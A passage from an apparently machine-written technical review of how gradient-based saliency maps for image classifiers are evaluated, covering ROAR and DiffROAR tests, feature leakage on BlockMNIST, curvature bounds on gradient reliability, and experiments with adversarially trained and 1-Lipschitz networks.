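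Changing the fill also changed how the methods ranked. With the old fill, Integrated Gradients averaged with SmoothGrad had come last among the versions of Integrated Gradients when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. With the new fill it came first, ahead of plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. This nearly reverses what Hooker and colleagues found, although they used larger photographs. A developer might therefore choose a different method from the ROAD results than from the ROAR results.

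Two versions of a test can agree on a ranking and both be wrong, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can infer much of what is missing when a speckled map removes scattered pixels, but not when a smooth map removes a whole region. This would also fit the results in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, was among the best methods in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients did poorly.

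### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to test a specific assumption, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. ROAR looks only at what happens when the top pixels go. Their test, DiffROAR, keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and trains a new network, then keeps only the bottom k% and trains another:

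DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the two networks reach 70% and 60%, the score is 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They used simple fully connected networks for house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes.

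| Dataset | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive | Positive and clearly higher |
| Fashion MNIST | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

The scores rose with the size of the changes used in adversarial training. Results on CIFAR-10 were broadly similar for three other architectures. At k = 20%, their standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while their adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

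The term shared by all the logits doesn't cause the negative scores. It can't affect the gradient of the loss, and when Shah and colleagues repeated the test for both ResNets with that gradient, the standard networks still scored below zero for k below 30%.

DiffROAR sets the missing pixels to zero, so it may still suffer from the leak that Rong and colleagues found, which comes from the positions of those pixels. Both networks in the comparison can exploit the leak, and it may not help them equally. Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of fill can't matter because they fill every image the same way, and they got the same results on CIFAR-10 with random noise. But the positions of the missing pixels still differ between images.

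The negative scores could also partly reflect how the pixels are arranged. If a network's largest gradients cluster in one area and its smallest are spread over the picture, the pixels with the smallest gradients give a new network a coarse view of the whole scene. A random 10% of pixels worked well on ImageNet, which suggests that such a view is very useful for classification.

### Does retraining test the original model?

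A larger objection to both ROAR and DiffROAR is that they show where a new network can find information about the label, while a user usually wants to know what the existing network relied on. Shah and colleagues call this the major limitation of both tests. They assume that the new network learns the same features as the old one, citing evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar things.

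That assumption is weakest when the data contain several clues to the same label. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia entirely from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and a map correctly highlights the tag. ROAR would remove the tag from every image and train a new network, which could learn to use the lungs instead. If the new network were almost as accurate as the original, the map would get a poor score even though it was correct. Someone looking for spurious cues should therefore cover the tag and run the original network again, even though the covered image is a little unusual.

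Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar weakness. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label. They then fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it stayed level until they began removing the relevant features. They concluded that the test without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

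But all 16 features also contained a strong shared disturbance, which the linear model had to cancel to predict the label. The best weights use the 12 irrelevant features for this, just as the skin-lesion classifier subtracted the brightness of the surrounding skin. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on those features. The retrained model didn't need them because the four relevant features alone are enough to cancel the disturbance.

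So a low ROAR score is reasonable evidence that a map does not mark the places with the most information about the label, which matters to a medical researcher searching images for signs of disease. The score is much weaker evidence that the map misdescribes the network. To judge that, an experimenter needs to know what the network uses.

### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, from handwritten digits. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, contains the same square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines in every image.

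The null block contains no information about the label. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole null block to zero almost never changed a prediction. A map of what the prediction relied on should therefore highlight the digit and leave out the null block.

The plain gradient highlighted both blocks in the standard networks, a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, but only the digit in the adversarially trained versions. Shah and colleagues found the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten. They also ruled out the possibility that the gradients are left over from the random initial weights. On their four real datasets, gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, and the two sets of values were uncorrelated.

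They propose instead that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. The digit is in the top block in half of the images, so the network has to use the top block, and the gradient there is large even when the digit is at the bottom.

To test this, they made a version in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit. When the digit was at the bottom, the networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, hardly better than guessing, so they had clearly learned to rely on the top of the image. The null block is equally uninformative in both versions, so the digit's random position in the original version must make the gradient spread.

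Gradients of standard networks have done better in other planted-answer tests. When Yona and Greenfeld added a shape to each digit, the plain gradient highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to classify. Given the BlockMNIST results, this success may not carry over to tasks where the evidence can appear in different places, as objects in photographs do.

### Why the gradient leaks

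A simplified version of BlockMNIST makes the cause easier to see. Each input has ten coordinates, and nine of them are zero. The remaining one is always among the first five, and its value is 1 or −1, which is also the label. One example is

x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with label 1

A network can solve this task perfectly by adding up the first five coordinates:

S(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

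The gradient of S is 1 for each of the first five coordinates and 0 for the other five, which never matter. The zeros are correct, but x₃, the only coordinate that contains evidence in this example, has the same gradient as the rest of the first five.

According to Shah and colleagues' Theorem 1, training can be expected to find this kind of solution. The theorem covers a more general version of the data, in which each coordinate becomes a block of several numbers with a little noise, and it assumes a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, meaning one that keeps its least certain training example as far as possible from the wrong label. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same size on every block that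 can hold the signal and is zero on all the others.

The classifier in their proof has just two distinct hidden units. In the ten-coordinate case, with T for the sum of the first five coordinates, its output is proportional to

max(0, T + 1) − max(0, −T + 1)

For T between −1 and 1 this equals 2T, so the network just adds the coordinates. In an experiment, a standard network with 10,000 hidden units also gave all five the same weight.

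The theorem covers a shallow network and very simple data, and it shows that a max-margin classifier of this kind exists without ruling out others. It also can't explain the negative DiffROAR scores. In the ten-coordinate example, the five coordinates with the largest gradients hold all the information about the label, so the score would be positive, at 100% minus 50%, or 50 points. Leakage makes a gradient less specific, but something else must make the large-gradient pixels of a ResNet less useful than the small-gradient ones.

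Adversarial training changed the result. Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every coordinate, and its gradient singled out the coordinate with the evidence. The plain sum can't withstand such changes. Lowering each of the first five coordinates by 0.35 takes S from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the label. A network can protect itself by ignoring each coordinate until it passes a threshold, for example with

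S(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1)], over the first five coordinates

After the same change, S is still 0.75. A coordinate at zero is below the threshold, so its derivative is zero and only x₃ stands out in the gradient. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to this network, but they could not prove it. They state it for changes close to 0.5, but that range can't be right for five coordinates, because changes above 0.4 reverse this network's label.

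### Is the gradient wrong about the empty block?

The gradient on the null block may correctly show how the network would respond to changes there, rather than what the block contributes to the prediction. In the ten-coordinate example, x₁ is zero and contributes nothing to the prediction, but changing it to −1 would bring the sum down to 0 and leave the network undecided. The gradient correctly shows that the network would respond to a change in x₁, just as it responds to x₃. Similarly, a standard BlockMNIST network has to respond to strokes that make the null block look more like a 0 or a 1, because the digit is in that position in half of the images.

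Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight. They are concerned that people use attributions to find the parts of an image most relevant to the prediction, and would therefore conclude that the patch was important. The result is convincing evidence against using the plain gradient for that purpose, but it doesn't show that the gradient mismeasures the effect of tiny changes.

Multiplying by the input solves the problem in the ten-coordinate example because the empty coordinates are zero. Gradient times input gives 1 to x₃ and 0 to everything else, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. But the null block in BlockMNIST contains white lines, and Integrated Gradients highlighted both blocks in that dataset, as did SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation.

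Even occlusion, the sliding-patch method, highlighted the null block in standard networks. It uses no gradients, so differentiation can't be the cause. The network's output changes when a patch covers part of the pattern, although removing the whole block almost never changes the predicted label. A user can test whether the decision depended on the block by blanking all of it and checking the label, which is how Shah and colleagues established the right answer.

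Adversarially trained networks produce better maps because the training changes what they respond to, although Shah and colleagues describe these networks' gradients as more faithful. The standard network responds to small changes in the null block, and the adversarially trained one hardly does. It is sensitive mainly where the evidence is, so a map of its sensitivity is also a reasonable map of the evidence.

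## Why smoothness should make gradients more reliable

Adversarial training limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output, and it made the gradient single out the digit in BlockMNIST. This suggests that smoother models have more reliable gradients. But "smooth" can mean that the output changes slowly or that the gradient does, and only a slowly changing gradient guarantees stable maps.

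### Limits on the output and limits on the gradient

A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖

Here f is whichever output the user differentiates, and ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs. L limits the length of the gradient but not how suddenly the gradient changes. A limit H on curvature does that:

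‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ H‖x − z‖

If f has second derivatives, this holds when its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, never stretches a vector by more than a factor of H.

The function f(t) = 0.5 − |t| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a small ReLU network can compute it exactly. Its slope is +1 below zero and −1 above. The output is 0.499 at both t = −0.001 and t = 0.001, but a small increase in t raises the output at the first input and lowers it at the second. Because the slope jumps at zero, no finite H bounds how fast it changes. By contrast, the function 1,000t has no curvature, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

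*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) gives an example in which the ranking of two features flips between nearby points. The function consists of strips on which the output rises one for one with either feature a or feature b, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1. At (a, b) = (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), while at (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The first gradient gives b no weight, but raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region, as SmoothGrad can, gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this rise correctly.

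SmoothGrad helps here because averaging turns a limit on the output's rate of change into a limit on curvature. If f has a Lipschitz constant of L, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a curvature of at most about 0.8L/σ, or about 4 when L = 1 and σ = 0.2. SmoothGrad without absolute values is the gradient of this averaged function. The limit applies to the original classifier only if it also averages its outputs over noisy copies of the input.

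### How far to trust a gradient

A limit on curvature tells the user how large a change the gradient can handle. Suppose the user changes only feature j, by an amount d. Let g be the derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ at the input, and let M be the largest size the second derivative along that feature can reach anywhere on the way. After a distance s, the slope can differ from g by at most Ms. Adding up these differences over the whole step shows that the true change differs from the predicted change, gd, by at most

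∫₀^|d| Ms ds = Md²/2

The true change has the predicted sign as long as this error is smaller than the prediction, |g||d|. That is the case when

|d| < 2|g|/M

With a derivative of 0.2 and M = 4, the range is 0.1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the gradient reliably shows whether brightening the pixel by less than 0.1 raises or lowers the output. No wider range would be safe for every such function. For example, 0.2d − 2d² meets both conditions, but it rises only until d = 0.05 and returns to its starting value at d = 0.1.

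Predicting the size of the change requires smaller steps. The error, as a share of the predicted change, is at most M|d|/(2|g|), so keeping it within 10% in this example requires d below 0.01.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed only that some safe distance exists for each model. A user who knows M can calculate one. The earlier ripple, 0.001 sin(10,000x₂), has a slope of 10 at x₂ = 0, but its second derivative reaches 100,000, so the calculated safe distance is only 0.0002.

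The range over which the gradient's sign is reliable also shrinks with the derivative, so the sign is least dependable for the pixels with the weakest gradients. The curvature limit M is still useful for these pixels because changing one by d can't change the output by more than |g||d| + Md²/2. If g = 0 and M = 4, changing the pixel by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.02, which a zero gradient alone wouldn't guarantee.

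Bounding the gradient's error when several features change at once requires the full Hessian. The function x₁x₂ is linear in each feature separately, so M is zero for both and the gradient is exact for any change to one of them. But at (1, 1) the gradient predicts that setting both to zero will lower the output by 2, when it actually falls by 1. For a change δ to the whole input, the error is at most H‖δ‖²/2, where H bounds the Hessian's spectral norm. In this example H is 1 and ‖δ‖² is 2, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual error.

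This limit grows quickly with the number of pixels. Suppose a hospital's tag covers 400 pixels and blanking it changes each pixel by 0.5. The input then moves a distance of 10, and with H = 4 the error could be as large as 200, so the guarantee is useless.

Yeh and colleagues use the same reasoning to connect faithfulness with stability. They measure unfaithfulness by choosing a distribution of changes I, predicting the effect of each from the attributions A, and averaging the squared error:

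infidelity = E[(I · A − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

If the explanation A is the gradient and the Hessian's norm never exceeds H, the infidelity is at most H²/4 times the average of ‖I‖⁴. The published bound is looser, with ½ in place of ¼. The gradient changes by at most Hr when the input moves a distance r. Lower curvature therefore tightens the limits on both infidelity and gradient change.

### Curvature and fragile maps

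The curvature limit also helps explain how researchers can find two almost identical images with very different maps. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) credits Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) with showing that large Hessians are the main reason for unstable gradients. Moving the input by a small δ changes the gradient by approximately the Hessian times δ, so an attacker looks for a direction in which the Hessian is large but the output hardly changes.

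The function f = x₁ + 50x₂² has gradient (1, 0) at the point (0, 0). Raising x₂ to 0.02 increases the output by only 0.02 but changes the gradient to (1, 2), so x₂ now ranks above x₁.

The size of the Hessian depends on the scale of the output. Dividing f by 100 also divides its gradient and Hessian by 100, but the map has the same pattern and is just as fragile. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient:

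C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The normalised curvature is 100 for the example at (0, 0), and scaling f does not change this value, apart from the effect of ε. For a function of one feature, M/|g| corresponds to C, so the range derived above is 2/C. With a derivative of 0.2 and M = 4, C is 20 and the range is again 0.1.

Their stability bound says that if C never exceeds c within a distance r of the input, then

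‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ rc · exp(rc), for ‖δ‖ = r

The exponential appears because the gradient can grow as the input moves. The constant c limits the Hessian relative to the local gradient, so a longer gradient permits a larger Hessian, which can lengthen the gradient further. With c = 10 and r = 0.01, the gradient can change by at most about 11% of its length. With r = 0.1, the bound is about 270%, which is too loose to rule out a completely different map.

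Even an 11% limit would allow about 30 pixels to reverse sign if the gradient were spread evenly over 10,000 pixels. The limit therefore does more to preserve the map's overall pattern than the ranking of pixels with similar values.

Applying the bound requires knowing the highest curvature around the input, which is hard to find. In a ReLU network, the Hessian of a logit is zero wherever it exists, because the gradient changes only at kinks. Measuring the Hessian at the input would therefore make the gradient look perfectly stable when it may not be. Srinivas and colleagues replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version given by log(1 + exp(βz))/β, whose normalised curvature is at most β.

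They then relate the curvature of the whole network to that of its layers. For a chain of layers with one number each, the chain rule gives

|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| · (product of the slopes of the layers before i, in absolute value)

If a first layer multiplies its input by 10 and a softplus with β = 5 follows, the normalised curvature can reach 50. Limiting the slopes of individual layers therefore helps control curvature when the activations are smooth, although a Lipschitz limit doesn't control it in a network with kinks.

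For real networks, the corresponding bound also multiplies each term by the layer's width and is very loose. It is used to design a training penalty rather than to certify a particular range. Neither a low penalty nor a low average curvature on test images gives a guarantee for an individual photograph.

### Robustness does not guarantee stable gradients

Both papers also connect smoothness with robustness to adversarial changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that, for changes of size up to ε, the expected loss under attack is at most

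ordinary loss + ε · E‖∇f‖ + (ε²/2) · E[largest ‖∇²f‖ nearby]

They conclude that adversarial training effectively penalises large gradients and Hessians. But the inequality shows only that small gradients and Hessians are enough for a low loss under attack. Training could reduce that loss without reducing the upper bound the inequality places on it.

The ripple, 0.001 sin(10,000x₂), never changes by more than 0.002 when the input changes by up to 0.01, yet the gradient and Hessian terms in the bound can add up to 5.1. An attacker can easily use the ripple to change a map, with little effect on the prediction.

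Srinivas and colleagues similarly claim that low curvature is necessary for robustness. Their proposition also gives only an upper limit on the change in output, and the ripple is a counterexample to the claim. Adversarial training may well reduce curvature in practice, but that has to be tested by experiment.

### Robustness away from the data

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju give a different reason to expect good gradients from robust models, based on the gradient's direction rather than its stability. They assume that real images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. From any image, some directions run along this surface and others lead away from it, towards pictures unlike the data.

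In the earlier example, two features are always equal, so the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂. The scores 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ agree on this line. The gradient of 2x₁ is (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) along the line and (1, −1) perpendicular to it. The gradient of x₁ + x₂ is (1, 1), which is entirely along the line.

Their first theorem compares the effect of noise u with the effect of only the part of it that leads off the manifold. As the noise shrinks towards zero,

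E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] → ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The ratio is 0.5 for 2x₁ and 0 for x₁ + x₂. So if a model is less sensitive to noise off the manifold than to noise in general, its gradient lies mostly along the manifold, and the converse also holds. The proof is short because, for tiny noise, the change in output is the gradient multiplied by the noise. For larger noise, the model's curvature matters again, and so does the manifold's.

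Lying along the manifold isn't enough for an explanation, since changing an irrelevant background can also produce a realistic picture. Their second theorem is the one mentioned earlier, that the best possible classifier's gradient involves only the signal, the part of the image that bears on the label. The proof starts from the gradient of that classifier's log-probability:

∇log p(k | x) = ∇log p(x | k) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

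If the distractor (the rest of the image) adds the same vector to the gradient of every class's log-density, that vector cancels, just as a term shared by all the logits does.

The paper defines the distractor as the part of the image that is statistically independent of the label, but the theorem needs a stronger assumption. The cancellation works only if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known. In the earlier skin-lesion example, the brightness of the surrounding skin is independent of the label, but the best classifier still uses it to correct for the lighting, so its gradient there isn't zero.

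Evidence that can appear in different places causes another problem. In the ten-coordinate version of BlockMNIST, one of the first five coordinates is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. If we add a little Gaussian noise to the data, the class probabilities are defined everywhere and we can work out the best possible classifier. For an input with a 1 in the third coordinate, this classifier's gradient over the first five coordinates is proportional to (¼, ¼, 1, ¼, ¼). The gradient is largest at the third coordinate, but it isn't zero at the empty ones, because a −1 in any of them would favour the other label. Some of the leakage that Shah and colleagues found would therefore remain even in an ideal classifier.

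Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju hypothesize that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, but neither theorem shows this. Their main argument is that a penalty on gradients acts equally in all directions, while reducing the classification loss requires the output to change along the manifold, where the training images differ. Training should therefore shrink the gradient in the other directions first, because doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. With the duplicated features, a penalty on the squared length of the gradient is 2 for x₁ + x₂ and 4 for 2x₁, so it favors x₁ + x₂. The mechanism is plausible, and the argument is exact for linear models with data in a flat subspace, but their paper has no proof for deep networks.

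### Gradients that point to the decision boundary

For one kind of classifier, a Lipschitz limit does give the gradient a precise meaning at a distance. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study classifiers based on optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Here the distributions are the images of two classes, A and B. The classifier assigns an image to A if f is positive and to B if f is negative. Training keeps the Lipschitz constant of f at 1 or less and minimises

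E_B[f] − E_A[f] + λ · E[max(0, m − y f(x))]

where y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The first two terms push the average outputs for the classes apart, and the last, with weight λ, penalises images whose output isn't on the correct side by a margin of at least m.

The optimal transport plan pairs each image x in class A with an image z in class B. For the best possible f, the output falls by exactly ‖x − z‖ between them, the largest drop that the Lipschitz limit allows. The output must therefore fall at a rate of 1 all along the straight line from x to z. Since no direction can be steeper, the gradient at x has length 1 and points directly away from z. Moving against it for a distance of f(x) brings the output to zero:

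x_boundary = x − f(x) ∇f(x)

No boundary point can be closer than f(x), because reducing the output to zero requires moving at least that far. For example, f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ has an output of 5 at (3, 4) and a gradient of (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 5 times the gradient from (3, 4) gives (0, 0), the nearest point on the boundary.

This shows what would reverse the decision, which a gradient usually can't because it describes only tiny changes. Serrurier and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the input would have to differ to get another label. But the plan minimises distances between pixel values, so the shortest route to another class may not look like a meaningful change.

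The proof assumes two classes that don't overlap and a function that minimises the loss exactly, but a trained network only approximates that function. The proof doesn't cover the modified loss that the researchers use for more than two classes. The proof also requires m to be less than twice the gap between the classes, but that condition is too weak. If 70% of the data sit at one point and 30% at another, and m is 1.5 times the distance between them, the loss is lowest when the classifier assigns everything to the larger class.

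Even the ideal classifier can have an unstable gradient. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with class A spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and class B split equally between −1 and 1. With m = 0.4, the function 0.5 − |t| minimises the loss. The formula leads from t = 0.05 to the boundary at 0.5, and from t = −0.05 to the boundary at −0.5. Both results are correct, although the gradients have opposite signs. In the paper's networks, the gradients can also jump like this, because the networks use GroupSort2, an activation that sorts numbers in pairs and has kinks like a ReLU. So the theorem guarantees the direction to the boundary, but it doesn't give a range within which changing a single pixel has the predicted effect.

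### Choosing the output before limiting its curvature

Adding the same linear function to every logit changes all their gradients but none of their second derivatives. The logits 2x₁ and −2x₁ from the earlier example have no curvature, with or without the shared term 5x₂, so the trusted range is unlimited in both cases. But with the term added, the first logit's gradient is largest for x₂, even though x₂ is irrelevant.

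A Lipschitz bound limits the size of a term shared by both logits but doesn't rule it out. The logits 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet the first has a larger gradient for x₂ than for x₁, even though x₂ doesn't affect which logit is larger. The two-class optimal-transport classifier avoids this problem because its single output already compares the two classes.

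Normalised curvature can even make the irrelevant term look like an improvement. If one class's logit is x₁ + 50x₂², adding 100x₃ to every logit reduces that logit's normalised curvature at the origin from 100 to about 1, because the gradient becomes much longer while the Hessian stays the same. Raising x₂ from 0 to 0.02 then changes the gradient by 2% of its length instead of 200%. The map is steadier only because x₃, which doesn't affect the classification, dominates it.

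Srinivas and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. However, low curvature in the logits doesn't guarantee low curvature in the loss. They state that the loss has a lower normalised curvature than the logits, but a linear classifier is a counterexample. If its logits are 2x₁ and −2x₁, they have zero curvature, while the loss for the first class has a normalised curvature of about 3.5 at x₁ = 0.5. The work on off-manifold robustness has a similar mismatch, since its proof is about log-probabilities but its experiments use gradients of the logits.

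The conversion is simple for a logit difference, where the shared term cancels. If the curvature of each logit is at most H, the curvature of their difference is at most 2H, so a user who knows H can calculate a trusted range for comparing the two classes.

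## Experiments on smoothness-constrained models

Researchers can train a classifier so that its output or its gradient changes more slowly with the input. Some of the resulting networks are almost as accurate as standard ones, while others lose ten percentage points or more. Their gradient maps are usually steadier and look cleaner. It is less certain that they are more faithful, partly because the maps being compared describe different networks.

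### Limiting curvature layer by layer

In their work on low-curvature networks, Srinivas and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian during training, which would be slow. They limit the slope and curvature of each layer instead, because together these limit the curvature of the whole network. Linear layers have no curvature, so only their slope needs a limit. To set it, they divide the layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. They replace the ReLUs with a version of softplus that passes through zero:

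s(z) = (1/β) · log[(1 + exp(βz)) / 2]

For large β, this function is almost a ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line z/2. Each layer learns its own β, and the training loss penalises β to discourage unnecessary bending. A similar penalty applies to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and measured the gradient and Hessian of the loss on test images. The standard network used softplus with β = 1,000, which behaves like a ReLU but has a measurable Hessian.

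| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.42% | 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 70 | 77.30% | 160 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 89 | 77.20% | 270 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.29% | 350 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.44% | 100 |
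| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 76.96% | 500 |

Combining the low-curvature layers with a gradient penalty cut curvature to less than a tenth of its original value and lowered accuracy by 0.13 points. On their own, the low-curvature layers did no better than ordinary softplus with weight decay, which is much simpler and reached the same curvature without extra training time.

Adversarial training also reduced curvature to less than a quarter of the standard network's, although it doesn't penalise curvature directly and the theory left open whether this would happen. Low curvature makes gradients steadier, but it did little for robustness on its own. Under an attack that moved images by a distance of 0.2, accuracy was 16.1% for the standard network, 17.7% with the low-curvature layers and 38.1% with the gradient penalty.

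Srinivas and colleagues tested the gradients' stability by adding random noise with a length between 0.001 and 0.1 to the images. The combined network's gradients were about ten times as stable as the standard network's. The results followed the trend of a simple approximation that limits the gradient's change, relative to its length, to the normalised curvature times the distance moved. For a distance of 0.01, this limit is 270% for the standard network and 25% for the combined one.

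But 0.01 is a very small distance for an image of 3,072 numbers. Even for the combined network, the approximation allows the gradient to change by its full length once the image has changed by a distance of 0.04. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value changes equally, that is less than a fifth of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. Random noise usually changes the gradient less than this worst case, but the improvement still mainly helps a user who asks about very small changes. It gives no guarantee about larger ones, such as covering a hospital's tag.

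Gradients and Hessians were also more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. Anyone measuring a network's sensitivity should therefore use images it was not trained on.

### When robustness goes too far

The gradient penalty adds a multiple λ of the squared gradient length to the training loss:

loss + λ‖∇f‖²

Randomised smoothing instead averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. Srinivas and colleagues used both methods and adversarial training in the CIFAR-10 experiment where they found that the classifiers' gradients were most like those of the data density at moderate robustness.

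To find out why stronger constraints reduced both the resemblance and the accuracy, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions lead from one realistic image to another. They then compared the effect of noise in those directions with that of noise leading away from realistic images.

Networks with little or no constraint responded more to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. Strengthening the constraint reduced this response, while the response to realistic changes stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the response to realistic changes fell too, as did accuracy. The pattern was the same for all three training methods. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the most robust networks likewise lost accuracy and resemblance to the density.

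This supports the proposed mechanism, in which training first removes the sensitivity that the network doesn't need for accuracy. A developer choosing λ can treat a drop in accuracy on new images as a warning that the constraint is too strong.

The resemblance is limited evidence of faithfulness, because the diffusion model estimates what makes an image typical of its class, not what distinguishes that class from other classes.

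### 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Serrurier and colleagues constrain each layer so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs, which means its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is also at most 1. The researchers keep each weight matrix close to orthogonal, so that it roughly preserves lengths, because simply shrinking the weights would make gradients fade as they pass back through many layers. They train the networks with the optimal-transport loss, which takes three to six times as long as ordinary training.

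The experiments measured faithfulness by dividing each ImageNet photograph into a 9-by-9 grid and replacing a random fifth of the squares with noise. Faithfulness was the correlation between the drop in the class's score and the total attribution of the replaced squares. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attributions predicted the relative sizes of the drops perfectly.

| Method on ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 |
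|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.004 | 0.240 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.029 |

On the constrained network, the plain gradient improved from useless to weakly informative. When the squares were replaced with zeros instead of noise, its correlation rose from 0.049 to 0.147. Grad-CAM did slightly worse on the constrained network in both tests. Because the test removes whole squares, it measures the effect of large changes rather than the tiny ones that the gradient describes exactly.

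Serrurier and colleagues also claim that SmoothGrad is unnecessary for their networks because its maps are almost identical to the plain gradient's. Their measurements support this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the distance between the two maps fell from 0.14 to 0.0003 with the constraint. On ImageNet the distance was tiny for both networks (about 0.00000004), so the constraint made little difference. The two methods' faithfulness scores on the constrained network still differed widely (0.240 and 0.001), possibly because the plain gradient maps used absolute values and the SmoothGrad maps kept their signs.

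The gain in stability was modest. For small random changes to the photographs, the average rank correlation between plain gradient maps rose from 0.26 to 0.40. A Lipschitz constraint doesn't limit curvature, so it didn't guarantee a larger gain.

On BlockMNIST, less than 1% of the top-ranked 5% of pixels fell in the null block for the constrained network, compared with 42.5% for a standard network. Among the top 30% of pixels, the share was 32.9% for the constrained network and 29.9% for an adversarially trained one, so these figures don't support Serrurier and colleagues' claim that their maps single out the digit better than those of adversarially trained networks.

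They also compared the maps with ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising the object. The score is the rank correlation with the human maps, divided by how well people agree with one another. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.33, the 1-Lipschitz version 0.54, and a larger 1-Lipschitz network 0.57. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also scored 0.33, so adversarial training doesn't always bring a map closer to human judgement.

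Serrurier and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious cues. The scores are weak evidence for that because they measure plausibility, and a cue as small as a hospital's tag would hardly affect a correlation over the whole image.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested whether smoothing the internal signals of adversarially trained networks improves their saliency maps. They used Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ImageNet photographs in ten easily distinguished classes). For each dataset, they trained a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a smoothing block after its first block of layers.

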